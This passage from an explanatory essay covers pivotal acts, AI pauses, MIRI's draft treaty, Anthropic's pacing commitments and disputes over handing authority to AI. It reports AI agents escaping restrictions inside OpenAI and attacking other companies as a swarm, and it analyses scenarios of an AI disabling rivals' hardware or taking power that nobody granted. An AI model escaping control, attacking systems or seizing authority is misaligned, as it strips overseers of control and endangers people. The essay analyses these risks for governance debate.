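Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept that somebody could abuse it, but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever built an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and perhaps ten people or fewer would control it. That danger arises only if someone can align a superintelligence, and MIRI's main argument is that nobody can do so soon. The comparison therefore matters mainly to readers who think MIRI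 is too pessimistic about alignment.

Some people support preparing for a long halt but not the halt itself. MIRI's first priority in *The Problem* is an "off switch", the laws, tracking and chain of command that governments would need to shut down frontier AI. Governments could also use it in smaller emergencies. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) strongly agrees with building one, but somewhat disagrees with halting progress for a long time. Anyone who expects early AIs to do much of the alignment research has a reason to take this view. The drafters answer that those AIs may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on, and that a plan that only might work is an irresponsible gamble.

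### Where this stood in late 2026

For the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (So8res is Soares's username) that AI agents escaped their restrictions inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the company had implied. The episode is strong evidence that a leading laboratory can lose control of its systems and be slow to tell anyone. It is weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but a government can have reason to want inspectors without settling that question.

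A week later, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning. By autumn, MIRI could also cite calls for a possible industry-wide slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees.

Others thought a treaty would take too long. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence without a slowdown at perhaps early 2028, and argued that in many cases avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. He recommended pressuring the laboratories and California's government, and turning to the federal government if a much more serious incident occurred.

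No treaty of the kind MIRI drafted is in force. Its representative told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the political will for a halt did not yet exist and that countries should build the ability to agree on one. The American research organisation RAND recommends something similar for different reasons. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, it proposes that the United States keep its options open, which includes developing technology to verify possible agreements while also trying to secure a geopolitical advantage. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects official Chinese statements since 2017 that show a willingness to engage on global AI governance, though a government willing to discuss governance may still be far from letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

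## Whether AI companies plan to use a lead this way

In 2022, Critch criticised people who wanted a laboratory to shut down its rivals, and remarked that the successful AI companies did not seem to share their philosophy. No leading company has announced such a plan since. But the companies now use their AI to build its successors, so a small lead could grow into a large one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's code at over 90% in September.

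### What CA23 infers about Anthropic

The most direct claim that a company intends a pivotal act comes from the LessWrong user CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, posted on 29 November. CA23 thinks Anthropic means to get as quickly as possible to the strongest AI it can still control, then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. After that, it would let the intelligence explosion run its course and "gamble on a pivotal act".

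CA23 calls this a revealed strategy. The term comes from economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they buy rather than from what they say. A known weakness of this method is that people with different aims often behave alike.

There is plenty of evidence that Anthropic is racing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic after doing research there and at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early staff and investors the impression that they would not push the frontier, then releasing models that did.

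The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin listed Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the 26% of its AI development tasks that Claude now "leads". Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace.

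In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) describes a "Plan C" for a world that fails to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. Meanwhile, they would use their most advanced AI for alignment research. Just before the others caught up, they would release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. Alexander says that until about 2023 most people in the AI safety community thought they should prepare for something like this, because a global pause seemed so unlikely. He still defends the plan as a backup, though he calls it dangerous.

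Plan C does not have to end in a pivotal act in the shutdown sense. Once the companies released their superintelligence, its owners might use it to shut down the remaining projects, or they might use it to secure computers and develop vaccines while those projects continued.

| Step that CA23 infers | What Anthropic has said or done |
|---|---|
| Race to the most capable AI it can control | It works at the frontier and wants to stay there. Amodei denies that the aim is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. |
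| Pause and spend the lead on alignment | It has promised a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. It has not promised to stop alone for as long as its lead lasts. |
| Attempt a pivotal act | It has announced no such plan. |

The first row can't show which plan Anthropic has, because a company interested only in profit would race too. So would a company that wanted to lead in order to improve the industry's standards, which is Amodei's explanation. The last step would distinguish CA23's explanation from these two, but CA23 relies on inference for that step.

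#### CA23's arguments for the strategy and against it

CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but first defends it. It argues that existential security, a lasting state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low, is extremely hard to reach, and that few other plans lead all the way there. It also argues that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment were negligible. That condition would also remove much of Yudkowsky's reason for stopping rivals, because if nobody's AI were likely to escape control, the main danger would be what its owners chose to do with it.

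CA23 also suggests that people today are not especially moral, which might give Anthropic a motive to accumulate power. That motive would change the purpose of the act from preventing extinction to choosing who shapes the future, and the same doubt about people's morality applies to Anthropic's staff.

CA23 credits Anthropic on three more practical points: its models show fewer everyday alignment failures than OpenAI's, its commercial success gives it influence over policy, and it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. These are equally good reasons to want a careful company at the frontier whether or not it intends to stop anybody.

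CA23 first objects that Anthropic would have too little time, since CA23 expects its lead to be less than a month as things stand. Alexander's examples use leads of two and six months, and even the best open-weight model was only about three months behind in December. Alexander's version partly avoids this problem, because two leading companies that paused together would only have to worry about the next company behind them. But Anthropic's closest rivals would have to agree to pause, and they would find it hard to trust a company known to be planning a pivotal act.

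A month might still be worth a lot if AI did the research. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes "powerful AI" as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. At that speed, a copy could do between ten months and eight years of thinking in 30 days. But experiments and human checks would take longer. If a fifth of the work could not go any faster, a month would produce less than five months of progress, however fast the copies thought.

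### What Amodei has said a lead is for

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until accepting the offer was better for them than continuing to compete.

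This is the nearest thing to a pivotal act in Amodei's published proposals. The coalition would use a lead in AI to end a contest that could otherwise go on indefinitely, and it would back its offer with military force. But the actors are elected governments, the adversaries keep their computers unless they agree otherwise, and the process could take years. Critch would probably call it a pivotal process, though a country facing the coalition's army might not be reassured by the distinction. The proposal also concerns which governments lead, and would not by itself stop a careless company inside one of the democracies.

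By January 2026, when he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei was emphasising restraint. He wanted governments to start with limited rules and adopt stronger ones if the evidence of danger grew. He noted that government action can coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right, and he criticised the attitude that "No action is too extreme when the fate of humanity is at stake". Someone willing to gamble on a pivotal act would need a similar attitude. But Amodei was writing about regulation, and he thought there was a decent chance that much more significant action would eventually be justified.

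#### Pacing the frontier

In September, Amodei (2026) concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's escaped agents had worked together as a swarm to attack other companies. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

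He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted to gain that time without giving up the United States' lead, which in his plan gives American companies time to work on safety.

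On 30 November, the day after CA23's post, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, addressed the suspicion that Anthropic was racing to be first. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic is meant to show that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers is meant to make other companies copy them. He denies that the aim is to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices.

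Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead that doesn't involve shutting anyone down. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

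Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* fits this account. The company measures its success by five goals, one of which is for AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law". If that happened, many companies and governments would have made AI safer together, and Anthropic would not need to disable anyone's computers.

#### Fourteen days

The second essay also commits Anthropic to a waiting period that outsiders can measure. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei would like a law to impose a longer wait on every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it.

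Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the offer is so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that point by 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver should stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85.

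His calculation is generous to Anthropic, as he says, because it assumes no progress during the waits. The promise covers only the newest model, so staff could continue the same research with older ones. The longer waits would matter more, since six of them would add 360 to 540 days. That is about 12 to 18 months, the lower half of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

The voluntary wait also shows how hard it is for one company to be careful and stay ahead. If each wait set Anthropic back a full 14 days and its rivals did not wait, a 30-day lead would be gone by the third new model. Amodei therefore has a reason to want the longer waits only if they apply to everyone. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay it, whether or not others do the same. This is persuasive if stopping would delay the disaster, but Anthropic might achieve very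 little by stopping if a competitor would reach the same point a few weeks later with less care.

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that even a coordinated slowdown within the United States would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also working to slow China down. This fallback is closer to the shutdown sense of a pivotal act than anything in Amodei's two essays of autumn 2026, because it involves actively holding back a rival.

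#### Pausing in order to persuade

CA23's version of the strategy treats a pause as preparation for something else, but a company can also pause to get others to pause. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company favoured a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in several countries, stopped under the same conditions. The latest version of its safety policy had also dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop alone, a change Amodei defended to Calvin as necessary for flexibility. Yet Fortune (2026) reported training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI in early September, after the attacks by AI agents.

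The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* for a pause by a single company. The company would announce that it had stopped research on more capable models, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving concedes that the company would have to decide whether to resume based on ambiguous evidence about what rivals were doing, and that companies are not used to acting on such evidence.

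A company planning a pivotal act would be reluctant to pause, because pausing would give up part of the lead it needed. If the leading company publicly paused for several months, that would therefore be real evidence against CA23's interpretation. The 14-day wait is too short to be much evidence either way.

### Using AI to make AI safer

Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he set out a middle position in a 2025 essay called *AI for AI safety*. He pictures two feedback loops. In one, AI helps people build more capable AI. In the other, it helps them make AI safer. He wants the second to keep up with the first, and suggests putting large amounts of AI labour into three things:

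- safety progress, meaning better ways to build AI that does what people intend;
- risk evaluation, meaning a more accurate picture of how dangerous a given system is;
- capability restraint, meaning the ability to hold back when the danger is too great.

The plan depends on a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI is good enough to help enormously with this work but cannot take over, given the precautions in place. Developers would try to stay in that range as long as possible. An AI in the sweet spot might, for example, find flaws in a training method or design the chip-monitoring devices that a treaty like MIRI's requires.

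Carlsmith's plan, like the one CA23 attributes to Anthropic, would use advanced AI for alignment research before going further. Unlike that plan, it doesn't require anyone to end the danger in one move. The results can spread to other companies and governments, which then do the restraining. A single leading company or an alliance of governments could follow the plan.

Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts also challenges this plan. But Carlsmith needs only many useful contributions, so the sweet spot could exist even if Yudkowsky is right about single acts. However, it could be very short. A company that reached it with a month's lead would have to leave after a month or let its rivals pass, unless something held them back too. The plan therefore needs some capability restraint at the start, before AI has had time to strengthen that restraint.

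### The other companies

OpenAI once promised something close to the opposite of a pivotal act. Its 2018 charter committed it to stop competing with any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting that project. A promise like this makes losing less frightening, which should reduce the pressure to cut corners. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safe enough to help, and in late 2026, with Anthropic widely seen as ahead, the two companies were still competing.

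More recent statements from OpenAI are about slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's first pacing essay. None of these statements is a plan for what a company would do with a decisive lead.

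Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicts that great powers would sabotage any project about to give one country dominance. If that prediction is right, a laboratory would have to hide its preparations for a pivotal act from foreign intelligence services as well as from its competitors.

### The dispute over handover

In late November 2026, the argument moved from stopping rivals to whether people should stay in charge at all. Handover means giving AI systems control over important decisions, possibly permanently, and critics call plans to do this "handoverism". Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, according to people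 familiar with internal discussions. Mills also mentioned an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic responded that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills supported the report with Amodei's own remarks. Amodei told the *New York Times* in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also imagined AI leading research teams and giving orders to human scientists. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But Mills also quoted him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

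Amodei called the suggestion that humans should "surrender human free will" absurd. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes handing over government to AI but thinks letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

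There is little evidence that Anthropic plans a handover. The sources are anonymous and describe the opinions of some employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that Amodei's denial matched his other public statements. He dated the slide to 2023 and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks is clear for cars and cancer drugs, but harder to draw for an AI that decides who receives an economy's resources. The Straits Times noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

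#### Whether anyone has an alternative

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it was extraordinarily common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it. He calls this "the silent consensus". Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, denied that such a consensus existed and disowned the idea.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, also wants people to keep control, and has described how they might. People would use AI to monitor other AI, and aligned systems would use their lead over misaligned ones to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz reports that Barak thinks this approach will fail on the present course and people will quickly lose control. Success would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

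Mowshowitz concludes that "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI companies have nothing better to offer than a handover, which they know people don't want, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that wiser AIs will help everyone work something out. Every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, either involves something worse or would be unstable.

The instability he describes comes from competition. Suppose two companies use equally good AIs, but only one requires a person to approve every major decision. If the AIs' judgement is better and much faster than people's, the company without the requirement will tend to win, and the other will feel pressure to drop it. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon similarly observed that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. A rule that bound both companies would remove the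 pressure, so Mowshowitz's conclusion holds only if nobody can enforce one. It also requires that people can't supervise systems much smarter than themselves, which Barak hopes to disprove.

CA23 sees a definite plan at Anthropic and Mowshowitz sees none, so they can't both be right. The documents fit Mowshowitz's view better, because Anthropic's firm commitments are about its next few models and its proposals are about the next laws.

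#### When a handover would be a pivotal act

A pivotal act in the shutdown sense stops rivals' AI projects, while a handover transfers decisions from people to AIs, and either can happen without the other. If a laboratory used a limited AI to destroy its competitors' chips and then switched the AI off, it would have carried out a pivotal act with humans still in charge, even if only those who ran the laboratory. If a hundred countries let AIs run their hospitals and tax offices, they would have handed over a great deal without closing any AI projects.

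The two are the same event if the AI that receives authority can also stop every rival, and nobody can take the authority back. Yudkowsky's guardian for the Solar System, from 2001, is the clearest example. Such a handover would settle the long-term future, so it would be pivotal in Arbital's sense if the AI's values were good, and an existential catastrophe if they were bad.

One can also become the other. An AI sent to melt GPUs would have to keep looking for new ones, and if its operators no longer understood its machines, they might not dare to switch it off. Conversely, a government might put an AI in command of its defences because its adversaries had done so. Amodei told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary for that reason. If the AI could also decide which foreign data centres were a threat, it could carry out a pivotal act that no person had chosen.

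A handover of this kind could happen without anyone planning it, so a search for secret plans could miss it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to get regular reports on how far AI companies have automated their own research. Outsiders could then follow the shift while people could still reverse it.

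## The charge that safety advocacy serves other political ends

Some critics suspect a hidden plan behind AI safety advocacy as a whole, not only inside the companies. They argue that people who warn about AI really want power for their own movement, a future built on their own values, profit, or American supremacy. Only a few of these critics mention the pivotal act, and most of those write on the community's own forums.

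### Critics who name the pivotal act

The bluntest critic was a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion of whether longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) seek power. The commenter wrote that the talk of pivotal acts "sure sounds like an attempt to temporarily seize control of the future", without much concern for consent. The commenter also cited coherent extrapolated volition and Bostrom's essay on singletons, and thought Yudkowsky and Bostrom would accept fairly unilateral action so long as the resulting system took everybody's interests into account.

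Someone replied that Bostrom cared more about preventing catastrophes than about perfecting the universe. The commenter agreed, but thought this might make the view more dangerous, because most people would laugh at a demand for extreme measures to fill the galaxy with bliss but might listen if the aim were to stop everyone from dying.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related complaint to a wider audience. In his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, he argues that the path favoured by many people who worry about AI "essentially leads to a minimal AI world government". He lists the pivotal act among the longer-term ideas of this kind. His own philosophy favours defence, decentralisation and democracy. He objects to where the plans lead, but doesn't accuse anybody of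 lying about their reasons.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. In a debate about this claim, he gave the example of MIRI, which he said had been trying to gain a lot of power and had promised to use it for a pivotal act, not to replace governments. Outsiders can't easily check a promise like that, so they tend to resist whether or not it is sincere.

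Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought MIRI had been designing an institution for other people to run, much as someone might design a government agency without expecting to lead it. When MIRI clarified its 2017 strategy, it denied that it had planned to build AGI itself, which supports his account. His account fits MIRI's early years less well, because Yudkowsky then expected his own team to build the AI.

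The other critics' arguments below relate to the pivotal act only by analogy. They object to a small group's money, influence or beliefs, and "burn all GPUs" is an extreme case of a small group deciding for everyone.

### The charge as an argument

The parts of the charge fit together like this:

1. The movement's founders approved of decisive unilateral power.
2. People who believe in such power will treat ordinary limits, such as laws and elections, as negotiable.
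3. Advocacy gives these people influence.
4. So the advocacy is best read as a bid for power.

#### What the founders believed

Yudkowsky and MIRI did approve of decisive unilateral power, at least in their writing. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted the first superhuman AI to take as much power as it could get, but to serve all of humanity. In 2017 MIRI hoped that one careful project would end the danger for everybody, while leaving the long-term future for humanity to decide. Since 2024 MIRI has instead asked governments to impose a halt.

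The pivotal act is unlikely to be effective altruism's secret plan. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. One forum commenter, who thought some AGI group would have to stop the others, complained that effective altruists and rationalists had managed to "avert their gaze" from pivotal acts for years. In DeepMind's 2022 survey, only one of the five researchers who commented on the need for a pivotal act mostly agreed that one was needed.

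#### From belief to conduct

A person can believe that extreme measures would be right in an extreme emergency and still follow the rules the rest of the time, just as someone who would smash a window to save a child from a fire doesn't smash windows otherwise. But a person who expects extinction within a few years may think the emergency has already begun.

Rao's hypothesis about how this happens concerns what he calls the "EA formation", a network that runs from philanthropy and rationalism to AI safety and parts of the AI industry. In his view, its members reason about morality in an unusually abstract way and feel an unusually strong duty to act on the results. He thinks they will readily say they are 60% confident instead of 80%, but are much worse at doubting the framework that produced the number, including what it implies about who is entitled to set everybody's priorities. If he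 is right, they might override a limit because it had no weight in their model, without noticing that they had done anything high-handed.

In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) recounts that MacAskill persuaded Sam Bankman-Fried in 2012 to earn as much as he could in order to give it away. Bankman-Fried made a fortune in cryptocurrency and is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Torres argues that the effective altruism movement had taught Bankman-Fried to care only about consequences.

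Bankman-Fried is the best evidence for the second step, because he pursued wealth for the movement's stated purposes and broke the law in doing so. But he is one man, and many people commit fraud without any philosophy to encourage them. His case is better evidence of how a few donors might behave than of how people who draft treaties or test models might. To support the charge against AI safety advocates, critics would need examples of those advocates breaking rules to gain influence.

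#### From influence to a bid for power

Advocacy does bring influence, but the strength of the charge depends largely on who would hold power if the campaign succeeded. Under the halt that MIRI proposes, governments and their inspectors would gain a great deal of authority, and MIRI would gain none. By contrast, a company that persuaded a government to let it license its competitors would gain authority itself.

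Raising money, recruiting students and lobbying politicians don't show that safety advocates only want power, because people who sincerely feared extinction would do the same. To tell the two groups apart, we need cases where the safer choice would mean giving up power. MIRI now wants governments to forbid every superintelligence project, including any its allies might run, which is hard to explain as ambition. Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally, which is easier to explain as ambition, though Amodei gives a different reason.

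The motives of the people warning about AI are also weak evidence about the danger itself. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the history and politics of Yudkowsky's circle as hardly worth a reader's time, because trying to build superintelligence is "ludicrously dangerous" in any case. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the risk because of who is warning about it, but a weaker one to someone who asks whether the people giving the warning should get emergency powers, because the motives of anyone who holds such powers matter a great deal.

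### Power for the movement

Ngo lists the ways he thinks the AI safety community seeks power: raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, trying to shape the values of AI systems, favouring people who worry about AI risk when hiring and awarding grants, withholding research and model weights, and recruiting students. He concedes that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power. But he claims the community does so more than comparable groups, because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel great urgency and focus on elites.

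He gives no measurements for this comparison. Environmental groups also raise money, lobby and recruit students, so the list doesn't show that AI safety is unusual. His better evidence is the reaction to AI safety, which he says includes press campaigns that treat it as a conspiracy, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, and a rival movement built around open-source AI. He expects this resistance whatever people's motives are, because arguments for a policy are often excuses for gaining power, so it makes sense to look at who would gain.

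Ngo recommends work that informs the public or keeps power from concentrating, and more attention to whether decision-makers are competent than to whether they already worry about AI. He later added, in what he thought might be the most important point, that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that things go well will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan. Their attempts provoke a backlash, which worries them more, so they try to gain more control. A reader, Will Aldred, suggested roughly the response Ngo feared, which was that the community could also get better at winning power struggles. Aldred admitted that this would be uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree.

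Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point and mentioned the pivotal act by name. The writer observed that when people imagine personally saving the world, most of their stories involve gaining power, although the human pursuit of power is already one of the main causes of the danger. The writer called the pivotal act framing "particularly dangerous" and preferred cooperation.

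#### Money and the claim of a takeover

Rao and Torres both think the movement is becoming too powerful, but they disagree about its character. Rao has friends in it whose integrity he rates at least as high as his own, and he wants outsiders to check its power. Torres calls it "a dangerous cult" and expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring it many billions of dollars. Torres (2026) subtitled an October article, *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?*, with the claim that effective altruism "is taking over the world".

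The wealth is real, since Anthropic's founders have pledged $112 billion, but they pledged to give it away and didn't promise all of it to effective altruist organisations. The movement is also less united than the word "takeover" implies. One member complained on its forum that prominent people now build talent pipelines and political alliances around AI and treat effective altruism as an idea that has served its purpose. Another described AI safety groups displacing effective altruist ones on university campuses. These changes could give people who worry about AI more influence while weakening the movement that Torres blames.

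#### The *Stanford Review*'s investigation

The most detailed accusation of coordination appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Justin Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. His case rests mainly on the sequence of events. Two days after OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's escaped agents, two congressmen who had received donations from Anthropic introduced AI bills. Within another week, 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

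Wang then traces the nonprofits' connections. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. Hedley was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, donated in April to a political committee that gets most of its money indirectly from Anthropic.

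These facts show that the organisers were familiar with each other's circles and already cared about AI policy, but not that anyone planned the campaign before the attack gave them a reason for it. Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed in 2022, for instance, and Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025. A critic could use the same method on the *Review*. Peter Thiel co-founded both it and the military contractor Palantir, but this would not show that Wang wrote on Thiel's behalf.

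Such ties are weak evidence of a premeditated plot. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% suspicion of one, and that ties of this kind would exist in 95% of plots and 80% of sincere campaigns, because people with an unusual worry tend to know each other and rely on the same few funders. Finding the ties should then raise the suspicion only to about 23%. A plan for the campaign dated before the attack would be much stronger evidence. If investigators would find such a document in 30% of plots and 1% of sincere campaigns, finding one would raise the suspicion from 20% to 88%.

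Alexander describes plans that the AI safety community has discussed openly. A global pause would require raising public awareness, educating politicians and developing the technology to verify a treaty. Plan C, the backup, calls for persuading the leading companies to take alignment seriously. He adds that some newer members have never heard of Plan C or think it is a plot to speed up AI. This suspicion among members suggests that the community is probably not carrying out a single coordinated plot.

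Some of the advocacy is also ordinary politics. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), written for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, suggests seven projects for people who can't work on AI full time. Wiblin argues that politicians fear blame for a disaster they were warned about, and that the public could have more effect than the AI companies. Public pressure can also serve a narrow group, but it works only if many people outside that group agree.

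### A builder's own ideology

In the discussion of DeepMind's survey, one reader warned that anyone performing a pivotal act would find it "extremely tempting to change the world to fit your ideology and politics". The reader accepted that such an act might become necessary, but said the people carrying it out should keep it narrow and leave the political system alone, except where AI safety required a change.

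Nate Soares gave a fuller answer to this worry in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He agreed that a small part of humanity must not decide how the future goes. He preferred a competent worldwide effort to manage the arrival of AGI, but he saw none, so he expected that some small group would have to act. He thought that group should do what it must to prevent the end of the world, then leave the larger questions to humanity as a whole.

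Soares's answer describes what a conscientious group would aim for, but it doesn't guarantee that a real group would do it. Even a sincere group would have to make some political choices. Suppose its machines are preventing all large training runs, and a country asks for an exception so that it can develop cancer drugs. If the group agrees, other countries will ask why that one received special treatment. If it refuses, it has put its own estimate of the danger above the lives of cancer patients. The group would also have to decide when the emergency was over, even though that decision would end its own power.

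#### Utilitarians and transhumanists

Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine "a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Utilitarians want as much well-being in the world as possible. If AIs could be happier than people and far more numerous, a strict utilitarian might prefer a universe of AIs to one of humans.

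The anonymous reports that some Anthropic employees favour a handover give the worry some support. But accepting AI authority is very different from accepting human extinction for the sake of happy machines. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. People who secretly welcomed that outcome would have little reason to publicise the risk.

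Other critics put Yudkowsky's campaign itself in this category. In the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres (2025) says that Yudkowsky and Soares use their concern about safety to hide a transhumanist agenda, which aims to extend human abilities far beyond their present limits through technology. As evidence, Torres cites a MIRI report which says that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". In their book, by contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence. Torres argues that a straightforward reader would take this to mean never building it.

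Torres is right about the long-term aim, and it might well surprise someone who had read only the book. But the aim does not seem hidden, since MIRI published the sentence in its own report and its draft treaty sets out conditions for ending the halt. The aim also doesn't change what Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to do now, which is to impose a halt.

The charge has a longer history. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists complaints that AI ethics researchers make about alignment researchers. Some say that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI until everyone else has. Others trace the whole field to eugenics and say its ideas came from seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

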